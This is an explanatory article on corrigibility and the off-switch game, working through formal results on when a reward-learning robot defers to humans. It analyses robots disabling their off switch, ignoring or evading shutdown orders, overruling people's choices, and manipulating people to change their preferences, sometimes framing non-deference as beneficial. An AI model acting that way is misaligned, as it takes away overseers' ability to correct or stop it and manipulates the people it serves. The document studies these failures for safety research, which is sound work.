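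The game is about *corrigibility*, a machine's disposition to accept correction or shutdown without resisting. A 2015 paper by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong set out what this requires. A corrigible machine shuts down when asked, does not stop people from pressing the shutdown button, does not press the button itself, builds only successors that also obey, and otherwise does its job. Soares and colleagues tried to add these properties to a machine with a given utility function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the result as, at best, a machine that is indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

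### Act, wait or switch off

The robot is considering one action, which is worth U to the human. The human knows U, and the robot has only a belief about it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act immediately, for instance by disabling the switch and going ahead. The result is worth U.
- It can switch itself off. The result is worth 0.
- It can tell the human what it plans to do and wait. The human either lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

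A rational human lets the robot act if U is positive and switches it off if U is negative. Waiting for the human's decision is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], while acting immediately is worth E[U] and switching itself off is worth 0. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, waiting is at least as good as either alternative. It is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative. This is Theorem 1 of the paper.

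For example, suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the human stops the action whenever it would have lost 10. The gain from waiting, which the paper calls Δ, is the value of waiting minus the value of the better of the other two options, so here Δ = 6 − 2 = 4.

Waiting is better than acting only because the human's choice depends on U. If lightning turned the robot off half the time, regardless of U, waiting would be worth 1 and the robot would do better to act. A robot that is certain of U has nothing to learn from the human either, so it should wait only if the human never makes a mistake. If it is sure the action is worth 10, and the human presses the switch by mistake once in a hundred times, waiting is worth 9.9 and acting is worth 10, so the robot disables the switch.

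### What the proof assumes

The proof relies on several assumptions, and most of the criticism targets one or another of them:

- The robot maximises the human's expected utility and has no other reward.
- The human knows whether the action is good for them, and the robot is sure that they will choose accordingly.
- The robot's belief gives some probability to the action being harmful.
- Asking is free and doesn't change what the action is worth.
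- The human's decision is the robot's only further source of information about U.
- There is one action and one round.

Free asking matters more than it might seem to. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, credit Freedman and Gleave with showing in 2022 that the main results fail without it. The gain from waiting shrinks quickly as the robot becomes more confident, so a small price is enough to cancel it. Suppose the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and the human is perfectly rational:

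| Average value of U | Probability that the action is harmful | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3.99 |
| 10 | 16% | 0.83 |
| 20 | 2.3% | 0.085 |
| 30 | 0.1% | 0.004 |

If asking a question lowers the reward by 1, as it did in the kitchen example, the robot asks only in the first row. Theorem 1 guarantees that the gain is never negative, but the gain may still be too small to outweigh an interruption.

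### When the human makes mistakes

Suppose now that the human makes the wrong choice with probability ε, whatever the stakes. In the example with +10 and −10, the human approves a good action with probability 1 − ε and a bad one with probability ε, so waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − ε) × 10 − 0.4 × ε × 10 = 6 − 10ε.

Acting is still worth 2, so the robot waits only if ε is below 0.4. More generally, if the action is good with probability p, and p is at least one half, waiting is worth 10p − 10ε and acting is worth 20p − 10. Waiting is better only while

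1 − p > ε.

The left side is the probability that the robot is wrong to act, and the right side is the probability that the human is wrong. The robot defers to the human only while it considers itself the less reliable judge.

Unequal stakes change the comparison. If a good action gains g and a bad one loses l, waiting beats acting when

(1 − p) · l · (1 − ε) > p · g · ε.

A robot that is 99% sure an action will gain 10, but would otherwise lose 500, should wait for a human's approval even if the human errs one time in twenty. Waiting has an expected value of about 9.2, compared with 4.9 for acting immediately. The same formula favours acting when delay or refusal would lose something very valuable, so a robot that is fairly sure a building is on fire might sound the alarm without waiting for permission.

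Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed a human who is Boltzmann-rational, and so errs mostly when little is at stake. For a bell-curve belief with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain from waiting is

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the human lets an action worth U go ahead, and π′(U) is how steeply that probability rises with U. C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is the robot's expected loss if the human overruled it at random. The first term offsets this loss when the robot is very uncertain and the human's choices follow U closely. The paper illustrates the opposite case with a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows that it should drive there safely and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

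In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues solved the game for any belief and any pattern of human error. They found that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

An overconfident robot is hard to correct, but giving a robot more uncertainty than the evidence supports wastes the human's time. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors tested the effect of extra uncertainty in a version of the game where the robot also gets a noisy reading of U. The extra uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to wait, but beyond a certain point it made the robot less useful. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Excess uncertainty did more harm when the robot had more actions to choose from, because a robot with little idea of what the human wants can't tell which action to propose.

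### When obedience costs value

People sometimes give mistaken orders, so a robot that always obeys will sometimes fail to help them. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies this in a game where the human gives an order in every round and the robot decides whether to follow it. One robot obeys every order, while another treats each order as evidence about θ and then does what seems best.

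Suppose the person in the kitchen asks for the wrong drink by mistake one morning in ten. They ask for coffee on three mornings and for tea on the fourth. If the robot starts with even odds, each request for coffee multiplies the odds that they prefer coffee by 9, and the request for tea divides those odds by 9. The odds are then 81 to 1, so the robot makes coffee. The person gets what they wanted if they asked for tea by mistake. But the game assumes that θ never changes, so if they felt like a change, the robot has overruled them.

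The optimal robot in this game acts on the mean of its belief about θ. Milli and colleagues prove that it never does worse on average than the blindly obedient robot, and that it follows every order only if the human is perfectly rational. Any extra reward therefore comes from disobedience. In their simulations, the robot obeyed less as it learned more, until it followed only optimal orders. Humans who made more mistakes eventually gained more from such a robot, but the benefit took longer to appear because their orders were noisier evidence of θ.

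These results assume that the robot considers every feature the human cares about. Suppose it scores actions on two features, and three actions have the feature values (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). If the human orders the middle one, the robot will never obey. The other two have opposite scores, so the robot always estimates that one of them is at least as good. The order might make sense because of a third feature, such as noise, but the robot can't represent that reason, so it can only treat the order as a mistake.

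In the simulations, robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes earned less than they would have by obeying blindly. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary at first, but still learned to do as well as possible. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving the robot too many features when in doubt.

Milli and colleagues also give the robot a trial period. It obeys the first ten orders while calculating whether it would have followed each one had that been the first order it received. A robot that picks the θ under which the order is most likely should nearly always find that it would have. If it often finds that it would not have, it probably lacks a feature, and it stays obedient from then on. In simulation, this protected robots with missing features without lasting loss to the others. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots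 should eventually judge for themselves when to follow orders, but that designers should err on the side of obedience until the models are better.

Inference can also undermine correction when the human makes no errors. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block game, the literal robot could keep building the wrong shape no matter how rational the human was.

### A mistake the robot cannot doubt

The robots considered so far were uncertain about θ but treated the formula that turns θ into a reward as correct. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) asks what happens if a programmer gets that formula wrong.

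In his example, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, so it gains 2 or loses 50, and a safe action is worth 1. In one game in ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus, so the robot values the risky action at 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. Both are more than the safe action's 1, so this robot always chooses the risky action, whatever the human orders. In 5% of games, the sign is wrong and θ is 1, so the human loses 50. These games contribute −2.5 to the average payoff, and no other outcome is worth more than 2, so the human's expected payoff is negative whatever they do.

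Carey then lets the human order a shutdown after the robot chooses the risky action but before it does any damage. This doesn't help if the robot decides whether to comply. It believes that continuing is worth at least 2 and shutting down is worth 0, so it treats the order as one of the human's rare mistakes. Its belief about θ may be correct, but no value of θ makes shutting down the better choice.

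Hard-wiring the button does help, as long as the robot can't get around it. The human can then order the safe action and, if the robot takes the risky one anyway, shut it down. That plan earns 1 with a working robot and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. Carey tried several variations:

| Shutdown mechanism | What the faulty robot does | Can the human expect to gain? |
|---|---|---|
| The robot decides whether to comply | Ignores the order | No |
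| Hard-wired button | Shuts down | Yes |
| Hard-wired button that the robot can avoid | Avoids it | No |
| … with a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does a working robot | No |
| … with compensation for shutting down, if avoiding the button costs a little | Shuts down | Yes |
| … with compensation for shutting down, if avoiding the button gains a little | Avoids it | No |

The last two rows use a simple form of Armstrong's *utility indifference*. When the button is pressed, the robot receives as much utility for shutting down as it would have expected from continuing. Its behaviour then depends on trivial differences. For example, it would take the button apart if it could gain a little by using the parts for something else.

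A defender of the off-switch result can reply that Carey's robot was not uncertain enough. Suppose it had assigned a 10% probability to having the wrong sign. A shutdown order makes sense only if the sign is wrong and θ is 1, which has a prior probability of 0.05. Otherwise the order is a mistake, and Carey assumes the human makes that mistake less than 1% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the order alone raises the probability of losing 50 to at least 84%, so the robot shuts down.

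This reply works for an error that someone anticipated, but Carey argues that a robot would need to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that reasoning over all possible worlds and reward functions would take far too much computation. Designers will use approximations, which can have their own errors. He applies the same objection to the trial period that Milli and colleagues proposed. A robot might have sensors that cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one, and might always perform the bad one when it tries to do either. It would predict the human's choices perfectly during the trial, because both actions look the same to it, so it would pass the check and then perform the bad action forever.

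Carey's alternative is a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify completely, that overrides the rest of the system. The system should have no incentive to remove the module and a small incentive to keep it, even when much of its other code is wrong. He thought such a system could be described within CIRL, but his paper does not construct one.

### After the robot has learned what it can

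The off-switch game ends after one decision, so the robot can learn only from the human's response. "The Off-Switch Game" mentions this as an important limitation. A robot with another source of information might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself.

The example with +10 and −10 shows why. If the human errs 10% of the time, waiting is worth 6 − 1 = 5. Suppose the robot could instead disable the switch, study the human's past behaviour, and judge whether the action is good with an error rate of 1%. That would be worth 6 − 0.1 = 5.9. The robot still starts out uncertain and still aims only at the human's reward, but it now prefers to learn in a way that the human cannot veto.

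Designers hope that a machine will let people switch it off because they know more than it does about its true objective. The machine can do even better by observing people until it learns what they know, and then no longer deferring to them. Once it has absorbed all the evidence, it learns nothing new from their wish to switch it off. Yudkowsky calls this the *problem of fully updated deference*. Simulations by Milli and colleagues show a mild version, in which the robot obeys less as it learns.

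The main reply is that a machine in this position no longer needs to defer. If its hypothesis space includes the truth and it interprets people's behaviour correctly, then by the time it stops deferring it knows what they want at least as well as they can express it. Its refusal to shut down would be like the car's refusal to let the toddler stop it. If its model is wrong, the machine may become confident in the wrong objective, but Carey's examples already show that danger. On this view, fully updated deference is not a separate objection.

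The reply is sound but incomplete. A correct machine that has finished learning does no harm by ignoring the switch, at least by the standard of the reward function it was built to optimize. But people want an off switch mainly for machines that are not correct, and nobody can tell from the outside whether a confident machine has learned the truth or only settled on an answer from a faulty set of hypotheses. Both machines defer early on because they are uncertain, and both lose that reason to defer as they become confident. The off switch is therefore most dependable while the machine is still learning, and designers who discover a mistake after that cannot count on the machine being uncertain enough to let them fix it.

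The argument also depends on how much the robot still has to learn. If it keeps meeting new situations, or its users' preferences change, it may always have something useful to ask. It could then keep deferring to people, but only on matters where it still expects them to know better than it does.

### Listening without deferring

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to the classic result that more information never makes a single decision-maker worse off. I. J. Good proved this in 1967 for a decision-maker who gets the information free, maximises expected utility and is certain to update by Bayes' rule. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) argues that real machines may not meet these conditions, and that a machine that does may still refuse to defer.

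He adapts an example from *Human Compatible*, in which a robot called Rob considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. In Russell's version, Rob thinks the booking is worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with all values equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice agrees with probability 0.6, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18.

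Neth makes Rob more confident, with a range from −10 to 90. Booking is now worth 40, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Rob should still ask, but only just. Suppose there is a probability ε that Alice's answer is misleading, because Rob mishears her, she is lying, or she doesn't know her own mind. Asking and doing as she says is then worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε,

which is less than 40 once ε is above about 1.2%. Rob then books the hotel without asking.

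This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because a robot that defers gets information but also gives up the option of ignoring it. Suppose ε is 2% and Alice says no. There is still a 15.5% probability that she would like the hotel, in which case she would gain 45 on average. If she would dislike it, she would lose 5 on average. Booking against her wishes is therefore worth about 2.8, so Rob would book anyway if free to ignore her refusal. The free information does Rob no harm in this case, but it doesn't help Alice, because her answer doesn't change what Rob does.

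Neth accepts that Rob can reasonably refuse to defer when Alice's answers are unreliable, provided that Rob's prior is reasonable. Whether Rob lets Alice stop him then depends on that prior. The off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying people's preferences correctly, but a correct prior over preferences is presumably just as hard to specify. A designer could make Rob assume that people never send misleading signals, but Rob would then be bad at any task that requires an accurate picture of human psychology, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy.

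A more confident Rob would refuse to defer at an even lower error rate, so the problem can arise even if a rate above 1% seems too pessimistic for such a simple question. Neth also rejects the argument that such cases are too rare to matter, because a single failure could be irreversible and people give misleading signals about their preferences all the time. In another example he borrows from Russell, a robot has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the robot is confident that people won't mind, it might go ahead without asking.

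The two examples have different stakes, though. Rob overrules Alice because a bad booking loses little and a missed good one loses a lot. If a mistake would be catastrophic and a short delay would do little harm, the formula for unequal stakes favours asking even when the robot is confident. The orange sky is a problem only if the robot's model also underestimates how bad it would be or how likely people are to care. That is a serious possibility, but it would require a misspecified model, not noisy answers alone.

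Neth also argues that machines may not value information. Some decision theories give extra weight to bad outcomes, and an agent that follows one may turn down free information because it might be misleading. In the hotel example, a robot that judged every option only by its worst outcome would never ask, because asking could lead to a mistaken approval and a loss of 10, while doing nothing is worth 0 for certain. In inverse reward design, risk-averse planning kept the robot out of the lava. Designers may therefore have good reasons to build cautious machines, but they cannot assume that the same caution will make a machine ask.

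Exact Bayesian updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a real machine can only approximate it. A sophisticated machine would therefore give some probability to updating wrongly. However small that probability is, there are situations in which the machine should refuse free information because of it. Neth doesn't estimate how common these situations are. He concludes that assumptions strong enough to prove that a machine will defer may be too strong to describe real machines.

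### When the robot knows something the human doesn't

In the off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant to the decision, but an advanced AI system might know a great deal that its user doesn't. Garber and colleagues show that such a system can have a reason to bypass the human even if the human is perfectly rational, asking carries no penalty, and both want the same thing.

In their example, a human wants to delete some files. Their operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the human knows which. The assistant has code that works on only one of the two versions, and only the assistant knows which one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

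| Operating system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, a human with version 1.0 refuses the code because they expect it to be worth −1 on average, while a human with version 2.0 expects +2 and accepts it. The average payoff across both versions is 1.

The assistant does better by running code for version 1.0 without asking and asking first only when it has code for version 2.0, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4, or 1.75. When the assistant has the older code, asking always gets the wrong answer. People with version 1.0 refuse code that would have worked, because they fear getting the newer code, and people with version 2.0 accept code that will fail.

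If either player knows everything the other has observed, that player can make every decision. An assistant that has observed nothing the human doesn't know can therefore always defer to the human, even if neither sees the whole situation. This generalises the original theorem, in which the human knew U and the robot had no private information.

Garber and his co-authors found that giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In one of their examples, there are three versions of the operating system. When the human can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant always waits. When the human can see the full number, the assistant waits with one type of code and runs the other without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3 because the extra information allows a better division of labour, in which the assistant acts alone half the time. Giving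 the assistant less information can also make it defer less.

If the assistant could tell the human which code it has, it could always wait for the human, who would run the code only when it worked. The average would be 2, better than either policy without messages. In general, an assistant that can report everything it has observed can always wait without losing any reward. But when the number of messages is limited, adding one more can change the assistant's best policy from always waiting to almost never waiting.

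The human in these games benefits on average from the assistant's independence, so the assistant's behaviour is not misaligned. But the results show that a shared objective and a rational human are not enough to ensure that the assistant lets the human switch it off. Real assistants can't report everything they know in a form a person has time to read. A designer who wants reliable deference will sometimes have to accept a lower expected reward.

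### Rewarding deference directly

A designer who accepts that price can give the machine a reason to defer that doesn't depend on what it believes. One family of proposals uses incomplete preferences, so that the machine does not rank being shut down early against running for longer. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, instead puts deference at the top of a list of five goals:

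1. **Deference:** +1 for waiting for the human's decision, −1 for acting without it or for switching itself off.
2. **Switch access:** a penalty for changing the probability that the off switch works.
3. **Truthfulness:** +1 if everything the assistant says is true, −1 otherwise.
4. **Low impact:** a penalty for changing how achievable a range of other goals would be.
5. **The task:** the ordinary reward, which must stay between −B and B.

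The assistant maximises a weighted sum of the five, with weights α₁ to α₅ in decreasing order. The gaps between the weights have to be large enough that no gain on a lower goal can make up for a loss on a higher one. For deference, the condition is

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅.

With B = 10, for example, the weights 74, 43, 42, 41 and 1 meet this condition. Acting without approval instead of waiting loses 2 × 74 = 148. The assistant could gain at most 145 in return, with 84 from truthfulness, 41 from low impact and 20 from the task.

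With these weights, Rob would ask Alice about the hotel and accept her answer whether ε was 2% or 50%, because no belief he holds about her preferences can outweigh the deference term. The assistant in the file-deletion game would also wait every time. If it could send a message, its task reward would give it a reason to say which code it had, and the truthfulness goal would keep the message honest. Nayebi proves that the assistant waits regardless of what each side knows or how often the human makes mistakes.

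Nayebi contrasts his design with a single reward that merges every consideration, although his weighted sum is also a single number. His design differs mainly in rewarding waiting for its own sake. In the off-switch game, waiting is valuable only as a way to find out U, so it loses its value when the robot is confident or the human is unreliable.

A programming error could defeat this design too. If someone reversed the sign of the deference score, the assistant would avoid asking. But in the one-round game that score depends only on which of three moves the assistant made, so engineers can check it much more easily than a formula for everything a person might want. The proposal resembles Carey's small verified module in this respect. The goals lower on the list are harder to measure. Nayebi notes that current tests of truthfulness and impact work for conversations of about 4,000 tokens (roughly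 3,000 words), and that agents that use tools for hours will need richer data.

He extends the guarantee to many rounds and requires any new agent that the assistant creates to inherit the same goals. The proof covers assistants that have learned the five scores imperfectly, but it requires the safety margin for each of three goals to exceed 2Bₘₐₓ · γ/(1 − γ), where Bₘₐₓ = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅. The margin for deference is less than 2α₁, and therefore less than 2Bₘₐₓ, so the condition can hold only if γ is below one half. Such an assistant gives a reward two steps away less than a quarter of its full value. The theorem therefore does not cover the kitchen robot, whose γ is 0.9, or any other assistant that plans far ahead, however large its designers make the gaps between the weights.

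Deference also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Nayebi proves that a machine can be corrigible and harmful, or beneficial and incorrigible. To show that his assistant is beneficial on average in the one-round game, he has to assume that the human always stops an action when their information suggests it is worse than shutting down. He also assumes that shutting down immediately is not harmful on average. The toddler in the self-driving car would not meet the first assumption, and an autopilot flying a plane with no pilot on board would not meet the second.

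## What if the robot misunderstands how people choose?

A CIRL robot learns about θ from people's actions, and what it infers from each action depends on its model of how people choose. If that model is wrong, the robot can become certain of a false value of θ, even if its hypothesis space includes the true one and it applies Bayes' rule perfectly.

Suppose the robot watches the kitchen for a few months before helping. The person always wants tea but keeps biscuits in the left-hand cupboard, so they open it on 70% of mornings. The robot doesn't know about the biscuits and keeps its old human model, in which the person opens the cupboard with probability 0.9 if they want coffee and 0.3 if they want tea. Each morning they open it, the robot multiplies the odds of coffee by 3, and each morning they don't, it divides them by 7. After 20 typical mornings, the odds are about 41 to 1 in favour of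 coffee. After 100, they are about 100 million to 1.

### Is the uncertainty a red herring?

Cases like this motivate a common objection to CIRL. Designers who cannot write down the right goal instead write down a prior over goals and a model of how people choose, and the machine infers the goal from what people do. The prior and the human model determine which goal it infers from that behavior, so writing a pair that reliably leads to the right goal may be as hard as writing the goal itself. Some critics therefore call the machine's uncertainty a red herring, since being uncertain along the way does nothing to make its final belief correct.

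Specifying a rule instead of an answer can be useful, and the objection goes too far if it implies otherwise. The maker of a thermometer needs to know how mercury expands, but not tomorrow's temperature. CIRL would be a real advance if people understood how preferences produce behaviour as well as they understand how heat affects mercury.

In his essay "The easy goal inference problem is still hard", Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, imagined a machine with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do in every possible situation. He argued that even then, nobody knows how to compute a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. To do better than copy the person, the machine has to identify which of their actions are mistakes, and the table doesn't mark them.

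Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans raised a related worry in a 2017 essay on misspecification in IRL. A wrong model of how people choose may predict behaviour well in familiar situations and still give the wrong reward function, and more data of the same kind won't correct the error. Long-term plans are one source of trouble, since a week's recording of someone revising for an exam could suggest that they love revising.

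### Why behaviour fits opposite preferences

In *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved a theorem that formalizes this worry. They model a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, ignorance and bias. A pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) = π, where π is the policy the person follows. Like Christiano, they assume that the machine already knows π completely.

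Suppose that R rewards coffee and that p is perfectly rational, so p(R) is a policy of making coffee. Now define an anti-rational planner −p, which does with any reward function what p would do with its negative:

(−p)(R) = p(−R).

If this planner has the reward function −R, which penalises coffee, the two minus signs cancel, so (−p)(−R) = p(R) and the person still makes coffee. An indifferent planner also produces the policy π, whatever the reward function is.

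| Planner | Reward function | Explanation of the coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | R | They want coffee and know how to get it |
| Anti-rational | −R | They want to avoid coffee and always do the worst thing |
| Indifferent | 0 everywhere | They want nothing and make coffee anyway |

All three pairs predict the same behaviour in every situation. Asking the person doesn't help, because their answer is itself behaviour, and the anti-rational person would also say "coffee, please". The indifferent planner fits the person's behaviour when paired with any other reward function too, so the behaviour can't rule out any reward function.

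This is a worse problem than the degeneracy that Ng and Russell found in IRL. They assumed the person was rational, and an observer can often narrow down a rational person's reward function by watching them in more environments. More environments don't help when the planner is also unknown.

The theorem also limits how far a machine can reduce its worst-case regret. Whatever policy it follows, some reward function that fits the behaviour makes its regret at least half the largest that any policy could have. For example, suppose a robot cannot tell whether serving coffee is worth 1 and not serving it −1, or the reverse. If it always serves coffee, it could lose 2 compared with the best choice. A robot that tosses a coin loses 1 on average in either case, and no policy guarantees a smaller average loss.

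### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

The obvious response is to prefer simple explanations. An anti-rational person who happens to hate everything they pursue sounds contrived. In the final version of the paper, Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that simplicity doesn't pick out the true pair. They measure the complexity of a pair by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces it. The argument runs as follows:

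1. Any pair that fits the person can be used to compute their policy, by applying p to R. The pair therefore cannot be much simpler than the policy.
2. A few extra lines of code turn the policy into a degenerate pair, such as the indifferent planner with zero reward. Another is a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, combined with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else. These pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair can be.
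3. Turning (p, R) into (−p, −R) takes only two minus signs, so the true reward function and its opposite come out about equally simple.
4. The true pair probably contains a lot of information that the policy doesn't, so it is more complex than the degenerate ones.

Step 4 is a conjecture, which Mindermann and Armstrong support by pointing out how much detail a realistic account of human error needs. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A true pair would have to include exactly how much of each price was due to bias. People's judgements about what is rational also differ between cultures and individuals, and the order of questions can change how people assess their own values.

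Steps 1 to 3 assume a "reasonable" programming language, because someone could design a language that gives the true pair a very short description. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the standard degenerate pairs, but one can build other degenerate pairs that divide the complexity evenly.

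### What has to come from outside the data

Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that a machine needs *normative assumptions*, assumptions about the planner or the reward function that it cannot deduce from observation. People seem to share many of these assumptions, since we often agree about when somebody is being irrational, even though the theorem applies to us too.

One kind of assumption is about how a person reaches a decision. In an example from the 2018 version, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only a pair of tens in Bob's hand would beat her, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and think she will probably win because of the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think he will because he seems so confident. These reward functions are exact opposites, yet both explain the call.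 Someone who could read Alice's thoughts like a computer program could tell which reasoning she used, but only if they knew what each part of the program meant, and nobody has labelled the parts of Alice's brain.

Every CIRL robot already has a normative assumption, because it has a model of the human. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the robot will learn nothing or the opposite of the truth. A weak assumption that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want is enough to exclude the anti-rational planner. But it isn't enough to settle harder, more ordinary cases, such as whether someone who pays for a gym and never goes is lazy or has discovered that they hate it.

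Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman showed that a stronger assumption can help. They simulated people choosing where to eat, some of whom planned to go to a vegetarian café but gave in when they passed a doughnut shop. Their program considered six types of planner and inferred both the planner and the preferences with decent accuracy. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this result but attribute it to the short list of planners, none of which was anti-rational. Even within that list, some of the evidence only supported conclusions of the form "either the person is very erratic or they don't foresee their own temptation".

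### When the robot influences the evidence

A robot can misread the behaviour it learns from, but its actions can also change that behaviour. In *Biased reward-learning in CIRL*, Armstrong objects that CIRL assumes people know their own values and are rational, or irrational only in a specific, noisy way. He considers a robot that can start by manipulating a person, such as by tricking or drugging them. If it does, the person then pursues a new goal; otherwise, they pursue their original one.

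Say the person wants tea, but the shop has it only half the time, so a robot that tries to serve tea earns 5 on average. Coffee is always available. The robot could begin with a campaign of propaganda, after which the person would ask for coffee every morning. The robot can predict all of this but still has to decide what it says about θ. There are two main readings:

- The person wants tea, and the propaganda makes them act against their own interests. Coffee is then worth 0, and the robot should leave them alone.
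- The person wants tea if left alone and coffee if persuaded. Persuading them is then worth 10, and the robot should do it.

Both readings fit the person's behaviour, so the robot needs a normative assumption to choose between them. Telling it to ignore requests that follow manipulation would require designers to list every manipulative action, and if they could do that, they could forbid those actions directly.

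The second reading needs a reward function that depends on the whole history, while the 2016 game allows only the current state and actions. With that extension, θ is formally fixed and the robot is only learning it. Armstrong objects that this reading is false, because the person knows only that they want tea, and he argues that the robot still chooses in practice which drink counts as what they want. The choice also depends on arbitrary scaling, because the person would behave the same way whether coffee after persuasion had a reward of 1 or 1,000. The robot's prior over these possibilities therefore determines whether persuasion has the higher expected reward.

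Designers might scale the rewards for the two drinks so that the robot gains nothing by switching the person from one to the other. But they would first have to recognise "tea, or coffee if persuaded" as a mixture of two goals, and a simplicity rule may not identify it as one. Armstrong notes that someone forcibly injected with heroin might look like a simple maximiser of the drug's effects, and such a maximiser is much simpler than a human.

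Persuasion can be the robot's better choice even if it thinks the second reading is unlikely. If it gives that reading a probability ε, and coffee after persuasion would be worth V, persuasion is better when εV is greater than 5. With V = 10, ε must exceed one half, but with V = 1,000, anything above 0.5% is enough. Milli and colleagues found that a helpful robot should sometimes disobey an irrational person. From this, Armstrong and Mindermann draw the darker conclusion that the same robot would gain by taking control away from that person, or by changing them into someone who pursued their goals more efficiently.

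A defender can reply that the standard game doesn't include manipulation. It doesn't represent changes in a person's state of mind, so a robot built on it would have no reason to plan a propaganda campaign. However, if the robot influenced someone by accident, it would treat the resulting requests as honest evidence about θ. If designers replaced the standard human model with one that accurately predicted how people respond to propaganda, the robot could start to plan around those responses.

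### How much damage does a small error do?

No model of how people choose will be perfect, so it matters whether a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct reward function. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that this is often not guaranteed. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 if both rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and close to 0.5 for almost all pairs.

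They prove that no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible if the robot's assumed discount factor γ differs at all from the person's true one. This holds for both rational and Boltzmann-rational human models, in any environment where actions make a difference.

For example, someone can spend a quiet evening at home, worth 5, or go to a party worth 90 and have a hangover worth −94 one step later. If their discount factor γ is 0.9, the party is worth 90 − 84.6 = 5.4, so they go. If γ were 0.91, it would be worth only 4.46 and they would stay at home. A robot that assumes 0.91 and sees them go concludes that these can't be their rewards. It may decide that the party is worth about 5.4 and has no hangover. With larger rewards that nearly cancel, an even smaller error in γ would reverse the predicted choice.

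A similar theorem applies when the robot is slightly wrong about how actions change the world. Small errors in the observed policy can be worse. Under any human model where behaviour varies continuously with the reward function, they can hide an almost complete reversal of preferences. For example, someone who barely prefers coffee behaves almost exactly like someone who barely prefers tea. Excluding people with weak preferences doesn't restore the guarantee, because a reward function can contain large values that don't affect any choice.

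Some errors are harmless. If the robot has the wrong β for a Boltzmann-rational person but knows their policy exactly, it still ranks all policies correctly, because the error only multiplies every reward by the same factor.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion, though they too proved a negative theorem. When actions are continuous, such as steering angles, then for any set of demonstrations there is a human who differs very slightly from the robot's model but whose reward parameter is very far from the robot's estimate. This human behaves oddly only at the exact steering angles the robot recorded, and Hong and colleagues think such a person is unlikely to exist.

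They then prove that, under certain conditions,

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[ D_KL(π* ‖ π̃) ].

Here θ* is the true reward parameter and θ̃ is the robot's estimate. D_KL measures how far the person's real policy π* is from the human model π̃, averaged over the situations the person encounters. If c is 0.5 and this difference is 0.1, the expected squared error is at most 0.4. Halving the difference halves this limit, so under these conditions, better human models do lead to better guarantees.

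The main condition is *strong log-concavity*, and c measures how strongly it holds. Roughly, it means that as a reward parameter increases, an action that has become less attractive doesn't become more attractive again. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better should never make them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where the condition fails, but they report that many natural biases satisfy it. In grid worlds and the game Lunar Lander, they found that small errors in the human model did not cause large errors in the inferred reward. This was also true for a bias derived from real people's play.

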